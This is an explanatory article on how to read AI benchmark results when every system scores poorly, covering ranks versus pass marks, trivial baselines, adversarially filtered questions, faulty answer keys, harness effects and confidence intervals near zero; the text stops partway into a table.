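# Interpreting first place on benchmarks where every system performs poorly

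## What do a score, a rank and a pass mark each tell you?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions in biology, faulty programs to repair, or puzzles in an unfamiliar game. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) sorted 283 benchmarks just for language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. According to *DICE* (2025), a proposal for evaluating such models in context, developers use results to guide development by seeing where a model is weak and whether it is improving, and a record result encourages people to adopt the model. Developers need a score to guide their work, but a first-place rank is enough to encourage adoption.

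Testers run the model on each task inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A grader then marks every answer, for example by comparing it with a stored solution or by running the code that the model wrote. Under the simplest rule, each answer earns 1 or 0, and the score is the average mark, written as a percentage. Testers then rank the systems by score. You can't tell from the score alone which tasks a system solved, or from the rank alone how many it solved. A pass mark is a score that somebody has chosen as the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and a ranking doesn't need one.

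Suppose that five systems take an invented benchmark of 500 questions.

| System | Correct answers out of 500 | Score | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 6% | 1 |
| B | 25 | 5% | 2 |
| C | 20 | 4% | 3 |
| D | 15 | 3% | 4 |
| E | 10 | 2% | 5 |

System A ranks first despite getting 470 answers wrong. If every system got another 450 answers right, the scores would run from 92% to 96%, but the ranks in the last column would stay the same. If instead a sixth system entered with a score of 8%, A would drop to second place even though nothing about A had changed.

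### Three claims in "ranked first"

A reader who hears that system A ranked first may conclude that it is better than the others, that it has the ability being tested, or that it is good enough to use. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

A ranks first because it answered the most questions correctly in this run of the 500-question test. Calling A better is an inference about other questions of the same kind and other runs of the test, since a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. A leads B by five questions. The confidence interval (the range of true success rates that fits an observed score, at a stated level of confidence) for either system is wider than that gap, so the two may well be equally good. The case that A is better than E, which got a third as many correct answers, is much stronger. Repeated runs, more questions and comparable harnesses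 would help settle which system is better, but even a settled ranking would not by itself show whether A can do the work.

The second claim is that A has the ability the benchmark's makers set out to test. A system can have a real, repeatable lead without that ability. For example, if a multiple-choice test's answer key contains more Cs than Ds, a system that always answers "C" will beat one that always answers "D" every time. Testers therefore need to know the trivial baseline, which is the score of a policy that requires no ability, such as guessing, always giving the same answer or never answering. They also need to know what the questions require and which ones the system got right.

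Some notation helps with that last point. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes the performance of a system π on a single task instance μ as

ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)],

the expected value of the response R that the system produces on that instance. With right-or-wrong marking, ψ is the chance that the system answers that one question correctly, and a benchmark score estimates the average of ψ over all the questions. An average of 0.06 can arise in very different ways. A might solve the same 30 questions every time and the other 470 never, or it might have a 6% chance on every one of the 500. In the first case A can do something definite, and somebody could go and find out where it stops. In the second there is no question on which anyone could rely on it. One run of the test gives about the same score for both, and running it again would tell them apart.

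Burden distinguishes performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how well a system did on a test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure whatever in the system accounts for the result. In his maze example, a performance report gives the share of mazes that the system solved, which rises if someone swaps in easier mazes. A capability report might give the largest maze that the system can reliably solve, which should stay the same when the mix of mazes changes. He grants that a system with 80% is probably better than one with 50%, but if the test was trivially easy, neither is necessarily good. Conversely, a low score doesn't necessarily mean low ability, since 6% on extremely hard questions may take more ability than 80% on easy ones.

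A low score can also understate a test-taker's ability. Burden imagines giving a well-validated human intelligence test to a dog. The dog would score zero, at least partly because it cannot read or write, even though dogs clearly have some intelligence. An AI system could similarly score low because the test harness discards correct answers that are in the wrong format. So neither A's 6% score nor its first place shows whether it has the ability.

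The third claim, that performance is adequate, means the system is good enough for a stated use, given the consequences of failure. A score of 6% can be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. If the questions are open mathematical problems and a proof checker quickly rejects every bad attempt, 30 solutions could be very valuable. If the questions are about drug doses and a nurse acts on the answers, 6% is useless and 96% may still be too low. To judge adequacy, someone has to state what the system is for, who would notice an error, and what score would be good enough. The other four systems' scores don't affect that judgment, and all five systems might be equally suitable for an easy job.

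Burden argues that to declare a system fit for purpose is to predict how it will perform on future instances of the task. He mentions 2023 news stories reporting that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had passed the bar exam. A pass predicts something about a human candidate because people who do well on the exam also tend to have other qualities a lawyer needs. Nobody had shown that this holds for language models, so even a high score didn't establish whether GPT-4 could practise law as a person does.

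### Comparison and mastery

Educational testers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. W. James Popham's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014) describes how the psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War by comparing each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, the usual method at the time. This suited the military, which had a limited number of openings and wanted the strongest applicants. After the war Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which pupils worked through material in small steps and the designers revised it until essentially everyone learned it. Nearly all the scores were then high, so it made little sense to rank the pupils.

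Glaser (1963) separated two ways of giving a score meaning. Norm-referenced measurement compares a test-taker with a group of other test-takers, the norm group. Criterion-referenced measurement compares a test-taker with a description of what someone at a given level can do. Glaser wrote that the first depends on a "relative standard" and the second on "an absolute standard of quality". Fulcher and Svalberg (2013) quote both phrases in *Limited aspects of reality*, which traces the idea to Glaser's work on training people to operate complex systems. Applied to AI, a comparative standard judges a system by how it does against other systems. An absolute standard is fixed in advance, so every system could meet it or every system could fail it.

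Grading on a curve is a familiar example of norm-referenced testing. A teacher who gives an A to the top tenth of the class will give out As even in a year when nobody learned any algebra. FairTest's *Criterion- and Standards- Referenced Tests* uses the driving test to show how criterion-referenced testing differs. Everybody who knows the rules and drives reasonably well can pass. A norm-referenced driving test would rank drivers against each other, with half of them below the midpoint.

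One set of answers can support both readings. Popham's example in the ASCD article is a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A pupil who spells 90% of the sample correctly has probably mastered about 90% of the list. The same pupil might stand at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how the others did. For this reason, Popham insists that the labels belong to interpretations of scores, and that people speak loosely when they attach them to tests. The 90% supports a conclusion about the whole list because the words tested are a representative sample of it. Nobody has described the larger body of problems that the invented benchmark's 500 questions represent, so A's 6% measures only its performance on those questions.

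Specialists have argued for decades about what "criterion" means in "criterion-referenced testing". Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, finds two ideas in Glaser's article, an absolute standard and a specification of the behaviour that a test covers, and notes that later writers gave them different weights. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, held that Glaser had mainly meant a scale of behaviour from no proficiency to perfect performance. He traced the pass mark to Robert Mager's 1962 book on teaching objectives, and said that Popham and his colleague Husek conflated the two in a much-cited 1969 paper. Popham later conceded that he and Husek had failed to take a clear position, though he thought Glaser's text was ambiguous.

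The two meanings in this dispute match two of the claims about A. A description of what a system with a given score can do helps us judge whether A has the ability. A required level helps us judge whether A is good enough, but it is of little use without that description. Norm-referencing addresses only the claim that A is better than B, C, D and E.

A pass mark can itself depend on how other people performed. Glass gives the example of the California High School Proficiency Examination, which decided whether students over 16 could leave school with a certificate. Officials set its passing score at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors. Each student had to reach a fixed score, but that score was based on other students' performance rather than on what a school-leaver needs to know.

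Ranking people and checking mastery also call for different questions. A ranking test needs to spread out people's scores, so its designer prefers questions that about half of a trial group answer correctly. If a share *p* of test-takers get a question right, the variance of their marks on it is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and falls to zero when everyone succeeds or everyone fails. The designer of a mastery test chooses questions that cover what the job requires, and it isn't a defect if everyone gets the same score. For example, a driving test can't responsibly leave out what a red light means, even though almost all drivers know and the question is nearly worthless for ranking them.

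By this measure, the invented benchmark is poor at both ranking systems and certifying mastery. Its average score is 4%, and a question that 4% of test-takers get right has a variance of about 0.038, less than a sixth of the maximum, so such questions do little to distinguish between systems. The benchmark doesn't certify mastery because it doesn't specify what a competent system must be able to do.

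Burden classes common AI benchmarking practice as norm-referenced and thinks this approach suits AI poorly. Norms need a stable population, and when he wrote in 2024 there were only a few leading models and no good way to tell which belonged to the same population. There are more models now, but many are successive versions from the same few developers, and first place among five such systems means far less than the 98th percentile among thousands of trainees. He would prefer to measure systems against a fixed and sufficient standard. He admits that this is harder because it requires a much better understanding of the property being measured, and that understanding is weakest for broad properties such as intelligence.

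### The ends of the scale, and which end is good

The table also shows a floor effect, in which scores bunch at the bottom of the scale and barely reflect real differences between systems. Even if C were much better than D on somewhat easier problems, their scores on these 500 questions might be almost the same. A ceiling effect is the same bunching at the top of the scale, as happened with the scores of Glaser's pupils.

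A benchmark is saturated when its top systems score near the ceiling and testers can no longer tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) systematically studies this condition. A benchmark is stagnant when testers cannot tell the top systems apart but the scores are well below the ceiling and most of the problems remain unsolved. In both cases, the order of the top systems carries little information.

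On some tests, a high score is bad news. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a system can do something harmful, such as help make a biological weapon, so a low score is reassuring. If the 500 questions were of that kind, A would be the most worrying system, because its first place would mean it was closest to being able to do the harm. The pass mark would be the level at which a system could help someone who intends that harm, and developers would want their systems to stay below it.

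Underestimating a system is also a more serious mistake on a dangerous-capability test than on an ordinary benchmark. If a clumsy harness loses A some correct answers, an ordinary benchmark makes A's developer look worse than it should, while a dangerous-capability test makes A seem safer than it is. Much therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a system's best performance.

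Other safety tests report a failure rate, the share of trials in which a system does what the test forbids, and the system with the lowest rate ranks first. Some publishers subtract this rate from 100%, so that a failure rate of 6% appears as a safety score of 94%, and readers have to check which of the two a table contains. If the percentages in the invented table were failure rates, E would rank first, with 10 failures in 500 trials.

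## Where is the bottom of the scale, and why do all systems land there?

System A got 6% of the questions right in the invented benchmark. That is six points better than nothing only if a system with no ability would score zero, and on some benchmarks such a system would score well above that. You therefore need to know where the bottom is before asking why every system does badly.

### What a system can score without any ability

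R-Judge is a benchmark of 571 records of AI agents at work (an agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks). The model under test has to label each record safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of the unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

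A fraction π = 0.527 of the records are labeled "unsafe". A program that always answers "unsafe", without reading the records, catches all of these, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, because that is the fraction of its answers that are correct. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π), or 0.690.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares this trivial baseline with 21 models. Five models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. F1 does not count correctly cleared harmless records, so a model that misses many unsafe records can score below a program that cannot distinguish them at all. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records and had an F1 of 0.702. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B cleared only 4% of them, but its published rates also give an F1 of about 0.70.

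Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unsafe and on harmless records, separates the two models. On this measure, o3-mini scores 0.76, Llama 0.52, and the program that always answers "unsafe" 0.5. The F1 baseline also depends on the share of unsafe records. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the same program would get an F1 score of 0.947.

On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, a system can beat most of its rivals by never answering. The testing company Artificial Analysis built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics, such as taxation and software libraries. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and declining to answer earns 0, with final scores scaled from −100 to 100. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, or about 288 more right answers than wrong ones. Only two other models scored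 above zero. Early in 2026, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that still only five models scored above zero, led by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 13.

The leaders have since risen well above the baseline. On Artificial Analysis' results page for October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

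A score below zero on this test doesn't mean that a model knows nothing. Let *A* be the percentage of questions that it answers correctly, and *H* its hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of its non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than refusals or partial answers. The net score is then

*A* − *H*(100 − *A*).

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and scored 13. A model that got 40% right and 55% wrong would score −15 and rank below a system that never answers, even though it would have answered 2,400 questions correctly. If a model's chance of being right on a question is *p*, answering earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so answering raises its score only when *p* is above one half. Most early models lost points because they still answered when *p* was well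 below one half.

A model can even earn positive marks elsewhere for declining to answer. The machine-learning writer Raschka lists the weights in version 5.0 of the company's combined index in *AA Intelligence Index*, where AA-Omniscience counts 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate. On a plain reading, a model that declined every question would get the full 5%.

Multiple-choice questions also raise the floor. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is about 24% multiple choice, with at least five options per question. A guesser would on average get at most a fifth of those right, or up to 4.8% of the whole test. Random answers to the multiple-choice questions might therefore have matched the launch scores reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which were 2.7% for GPT-4o,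 3.0% for Grok 2, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Questions that models had already failed

Four strong models scored at or below chance because the organisers had selected questions that such models got wrong. Contributors had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed.

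The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve these questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers picked the final set. The best 550 questions won prizes from a $500,000 pool.

The low scores are therefore "partially by design", as Phan and colleagues put it. Fewer than one in five attempts produced a question that could go forward, and the models solved most of the questions contributors first tried on them. A score of 4% on the finished exam doesn't mean a model can answer only 4% of the hard questions experts think up.

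Why did the models that served as filters not score exactly zero? Suppose that one model gets one try at every question in a large pool, and that *p* is its chance of answering a given question correctly. The question survives with probability 1 − *p*. When the same model later sits the finished test, its expected score is

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[1 − *p*].

Two models that would each get 50% on the original pool can score differently when retested on the questions they failed during filtering. A model that always solves one half of the pool and never the other would score 0, while a model with a 50% chance on every question would score 50%. A filter model's score therefore partly measures how inconsistent it is. The calculation is more complicated for Humanity's Last Exam, which used several models at once, but Phan and colleagues give the same explanation for the scores above zero. They warn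 that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

A rise from 3% to 5% may reflect only different lucky guesses. The filter also complicates the finding that models were badly overconfident on the exam. Questions selected because a model got them wrong will include many that it answered wrongly with high confidence.

Filtering also affects how the systems rank. It removes the questions that the filter models would have answered correctly, which lowers other models' scores only where their abilities overlap with the filter models'. On the text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o1 scored 7.8%. The organisers had used o1 as a filter but not R1, so R1's small lead is no evidence that it was the better model. Filtering doesn't explain the whole ranking, though, since Grok 2 wasn't a filter model either and still came second to last.

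Nobody can work out the size of this handicap for Humanity's Last Exam, because every question passed through the filter, but it can be calculated for an older benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). *TruthfulQA* contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as one about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried an initial batch on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and dropped the questions it consistently got right, leaving 437 filtered questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model. The table gives average truth scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the target model and a smaller relative. The last row is calculated from the other two.

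| Questions | GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (target) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 817 | 0.236 | 0.209 |
| 380 unfiltered | 0.258 | 0.284 |
| 437 filtered | 0.217 | 0.144 |

The target trails on the full set but leads on the unfiltered questions, so the filter determined which of the two ranked higher. Even the unfiltered questions may be a little unfair to the target, because the people who wrote them drew on their experience with its mistakes.

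TruthfulQA became known for finding that larger models were less truthful, and the filter explains only part of that result. GPT-3's two smallest versions still beat the largest on the unfiltered questions. In the GPT-Neo/J family, which played no part in the filtering, the score on those questions fell from 0.384 for the smallest model to 0.287 for the largest. Anyone building a filtered benchmark can allow this sort of check by including a separate set of unfiltered questions.

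Benchmark owners also select questions after launch. When Artificial Analysis moved AA-Omniscience to version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell, although the company points out that the models had not got worse.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A filter that keeps the questions models fail also collects questions with faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question is kept as a hard one. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and that the filter models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and practically all 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to about 21%. If better models solve 95% of the sound questions, about half of the remaining questions are faulty. Careful review can remove these errors,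 but stronger filter models leave reviewers with a larger share of faulty questions to catch.

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed mistakes when it tried its agent on the chemistry and biology questions, and then audited the answers. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published, peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with 29 ± 3.7% of them. FutureHouse blamed the incentive the organisers used to build the benchmark.

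Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the audit covered 321 text-only questions and used both the company's agent and independent experts. They judged about half of the answers supported and called about a fifth "nuanced," meaning the verdict depends on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

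The exam's organisers arrived at lower figures. They had audited two samples of 200 questions from the whole exam, cleaning up the set between audits, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. After the FutureHouse report, they reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18% of them.

Much of the dispute is about how many experts must reject an answer before it counts as wrong. When Phan and colleagues counted a question as faulty if a single reviewer dissented, their estimate of the share of faulty questions rose from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. They prefer to use several reviewers and get a reply from the question's author, because in some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They also note that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can hardly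 look up. That is a reason to doubt quick audits, but it also means outsiders can't confirm that the answer key is right.

Wrong answer keys can't explain most of the failures at launch. The top model, o3-mini, scored 13.4%, and would have reached less than 29% even if it had been right on every question in the disputed 15.4%. Wrong keys matter more when the gap between models is small, since a model can gain a mark by repeating the key's mistake. They matter most near the top of the scale, where a perfect system would lose marks for correct answers. The organisers have announced a regularly updated version of the exam, and Artificial Analysis now lists a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond.

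FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, had errors on a larger scale. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems and reduced its hardest level, Tier 4, from 50 problems to 43. A difference between scores on the old and new versions may therefore be partly due to these corrections.

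Human answers can help to separate faulty questions from hard ones. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the chance that a person or system with skill β correctly answers a question of difficulty θ as

σ(γ(β − θ)),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, and γ measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard, but more knowledgeable people are likelier to get it right, so γ is high. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state. Skill barely helps with it, so γ is near zero, even if the same share of people get both questions right.

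Sung and colleagues score each question by how much better skilled people do on it than skilled models, with a deduction where the people disagree. Models now did better than people on two of the four datasets they examined, both built to defeat models. Their own dataset scored best. The method needs many human answers (they used 9,347), which would be hard to collect for an exam where each question may have only a handful of qualified readers.

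### How the marking rule pushes scores down

Many benchmarks give credit only for a task completed in full. Suppose a task has ten steps, and success on one step doesn't affect the next. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of such tasks. At 80% per step it completes 11%, at 60% about 0.6%, and at 50% about 0.1%. The last two systems differ considerably on single steps, yet both score below 1%. An all-or-nothing rule can therefore create a floor effect even when no single step is especially hard.

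CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems that each combine several challenges, produced scores of this kind in early 2026. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports a top score of 11.6%, for GPT-5.2, and several models solved none of the 71 problems. A model that solved none may never have got started, or it may have made a mistake near the end every time, and you would have to look at its intermediate work to find out which.

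Partial credit can change the ranking of the systems as well as their scores. For example, one system might do nine tenths of every task and finish none, while another finishes a fifth of the tasks and does nothing on the rest. The first would score 90% with partial credit and 0% with all-or-nothing marking, while the second would score 20% either way.

Which rule is better depends on how useful an unfinished task is. A report that is nine-tenths complete may still save someone a morning, but a software update that stops at the same point may leave a computer unusable. Artificial Analysis runs tests with both kinds of rule. Its test of office software measures the share of each task's objectives that a system completes. Its test of legal work gives no credit to a document that contains a material false statement, even if the document meets every criterion.

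Rounding the scores reverses the ranking of two models in TruthfulQA's results. Evaluators gave every answer a truth score between 0 and 1. On average score, GPT-3 with a chat-style prompt beat the smallest UnifiedQA model by 0.467 to 0.408. If the same answers are instead counted as either true or false, with a cutoff of 0.5, UnifiedQA wins by 58.0% to 47.5%.

The AA-Omniscience page for October 2026 also lists a different leader for each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

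### How the harness pushes scores down

An evaluation harness can fail to credit correct answers because it cannot parse them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* left Qwen3-32B out of its R-Judge comparison because the software could not parse 21% of the model's output. On another test, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models, so the researchers also calculated how far the scores could move if every invalid output were counted as a success or as a failure.

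Automatic graders can break too. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* also lists faults in other benchmarks. In the original OSWorld, which tests whether systems can operate a computer, changes to websites stopped the grader from finding the page elements it checked, which led to a 28% underestimate on the tasks in the Chrome browser. The paper also lists a lack of thorough testing in KernelBench, a programming benchmark, which inflated results by about 31%.

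Changing the prompt in a test harness can move a model from the bottom of a ranking to the top. With the default prompt, the largest GPT-3 model answered 20.4% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, fewer than any smaller version did. With a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, it reached 58.1%, the best result in the original tests.

Much of that gain came from saying less, because Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as a truthful answer. A system that gave that reply to every question would score 100% for truthfulness, above the human participant's 94%. Under the new prompt, the share of GPT-3's answers that were informative fell from 97.6% to 63.3%, while the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, compared with 87% for the human.

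More capable models can gain even more from a change of harness. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), published by the benchmark's operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, gives two results from the same day for OpenAI's flagship model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that included features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the working material it has in view.

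The foundation uses Astra's 62.7% to compare it with other models, because the standard harness is the same for all of them. The 99.9% score measures what Astra can do with good supporting software. The 37-point gap can't come from an inability to solve the puzzles, since the same model solved them with better tools for keeping track of its work. But ranking Astra's 99.9% against another model's score on the standard harness would be just as misleading.

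### When the systems really can't do it

Inability is a safe explanation for low scores only after someone has tested the alternatives, though it is the one most people think of first. A good test changes only one thing. Lin and colleagues suspected that models might be failing their questions because of odd phrasing rather than misconceptions. They therefore edited one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia or common sense. The largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models did well on the edited questions, and better than smaller models in the same families. When the researchers reworded the original questions without changing their meaning, the scores hardly changed.

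These results make phrasing an unlikely cause. The answer key is also unlikely to be badly wrong, because the human participant, who had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, scored 94%. The remaining explanation is that these models had a real tendency to repeat popular falsehoods under the default prompt. That doesn't show how they would have done with better instructions or further training.

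Humanity's Last Exam provides narrower evidence of inability. The models tested at launch could not answer most of its questions, since they missed too many for disputed answer keys or bad luck to explain. But the organisers chose those questions because leading models had failed them, so the scores don't measure what share of expert-level questions in general the models could not answer.

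## When every score is near zero, is the leader really better?

On the invented benchmark, A got 30 questions right and B got 25. Whether this lead shows that A is better depends on how much scores vary by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. A system's true rate, *p*, is the share of that pool it would answer correctly, and its score on *n* questions estimates *p*.

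If every answer is simply right or wrong and the questions are independent, the standard error, which is roughly how far a score tends to land from the true rate, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The true rate *p* is unknown, so testers use the observed score instead. For A, the standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94/500), or 1.06 percentage points. Scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence interval for A runs from 3.9% to 8.1%. B's interval runs from 3.1% to 6.9%.

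The standard error of the gap between two systems' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For A and B, that is 1.44 points. A leads B by 1 point, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.8, so B could easily be the better system. A leads E by 4 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.4, so luck is unlikely to explain that lead.

Miller's analysis separates two sources of luck. The benchmark's makers might have drawn other questions, and the system might have answered the same questions differently. On a single run, the standard error is 1.06 points whether A always solves the same 30 questions or has a 6% chance of solving each of the 500. Averaging ten runs cuts the standard error to about a third of a point if A has a 6% chance on every question, but if it always solves the same 30, only adding new questions would reduce it.

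The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for questions sharing a passage. Twenty questions that depend on one theorem likewise provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated questions.

### Where the usual interval breaks down

If a system gets none of ten questions right, its observed score is 0, so the formula gives a standard error of 0 and an interval from 0% to 0%. Ten failures don't prove that the system can never succeed. For one right answer out of 100, the formula gives an interval from −1% to 3%, which includes negative rates, which are impossible.

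Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates and counted how often 95% confidence intervals contained those rates. With 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They spread the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so most were well above zero. The usual interval is less reliable near zero. For a system with a true rate of 2% on 100 questions, it misses about 13% of the time, nearly always because the system scored 0.

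Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, or a simple Bayesian one. Wilson's method goes through every possible true rate and works out the standard error that this rate would produce. It keeps the rates for which the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Writing *s* for the observed score and *z* for 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

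A's interval barely changes, moving to between 4.2% and 8.4%. For the system with none out of ten, the interval becomes 0% to 28%.

With zero successes you can also get a bound without any approximation. A system with true rate *p* fails *n* independent questions in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

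*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a system solves none of ten questions, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its true solve rate is 26%. A system that would solve a quarter of all such problems has about a 1 in 18 chance of missing all ten. For larger tests, the bound is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions.

| Questions, all failed | Highest true rate still compatible |
| --- | --- |
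| 10 | 26% |
| 68 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,500 | 0.12% |

These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. The two-sided exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval allows 2.5% at each end, and its upper limit for ten questions is 31%. Bowyer and colleagues find that this interval is generally wider than necessary.

First Proof (2026), which tests AI systems on research mathematics, reported in October that its only entrant built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved none of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, which runs on Astra, solved nine. The Kimi system might still solve as many as a quarter of comparable problems, but ten problems are enough to distinguish it from Astra. If the two were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as seven to zero would occur about 3 times in 1,000. A split at least as lopsided as nine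 to seven would occur 58% of the time between equally good systems, so the test doesn't settle whether ProofCouncil improves on Astra.

### How many questions would settle it?

It's a common mistake to think that a one-point gap is especially hard to detect when scores are near zero. It is easier there, because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks towards the ends of the scale and takes the noise with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap, each system needs roughly

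7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the chance of detection. The formula assumes independent questions and a separate set for each system.

| True rates | Gap in points | Questions per system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 51% | 1 | about 39,000 |
| 5% and 6% | 1 | about 8,200 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 | about 2,300 |
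| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.1 | about 23,500 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 | about 80 |

Near zero, the gaps between scores are tiny. A system that scores twice as high as its rival leads by 20 points if the rival scores 20%, but by a tenth of a point if the rival scores 0.1%. Scores near zero are less noisy, but the number of questions needed to distinguish two systems grows with the inverse square of the gap, which more than cancels that benefit. The invented benchmark's 500 questions would be plenty to distinguish 20% from 40%, but they are about a sixteenth of the number needed to distinguish A from B.

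### The luckiest of ten equal systems

So far the comparison has been between two systems chosen before their scores were known. The leader of a leaderboard is chosen for having the highest score, which favours whichever system was lucky.

If ten systems each have a true success rate of 2% and answer 100 questions, each has a 14% chance of getting four or more right. The chance that all ten get fewer than four right is 0.859¹⁰, or 22%, so the best system has a 78% chance of scoring 4% or more. The best score averages 4.4%, more than double the true rate. The chance that at least one system scores zero is 76%. A typical table would therefore show a clear leader and at least one total failure, even though all ten systems are equally good.

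If the leader were tested on 100 new questions, its expected score would be 2%, the same as everyone else's. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Choosing the leader on one set of questions and measuring its lead on another removes this bias. A developer that tries ten harness settings and reports the best result creates the same bias before the score reaches a leaderboard.

The 78% figure depends on results being independent across the ten systems as well as across questions. In practice, systems tend to succeed on the same questions. If all ten always solved the same ones, they would tie, and luck could produce a high score but no false leader. Real systems fall between independence and complete overlap, so the true probability is probably lower than 78%. You can only estimate it from question-by-question results.

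### Using the same questions, and ranking the whole table

Those results also allow a better comparison of A and B, which took the same 500 questions. Questions that both solved or both missed don't help to choose between them, so the comparison rests on the questions that only one of them solved. If the two systems are equally good, each such question is like a coin toss, and the test is whether the tosses came out too lopsided. The totals of 30 and 25 fit many different patterns:

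| Both solved | Only A solved | Only B solved | Chance of a split this lopsided if the systems are equal |
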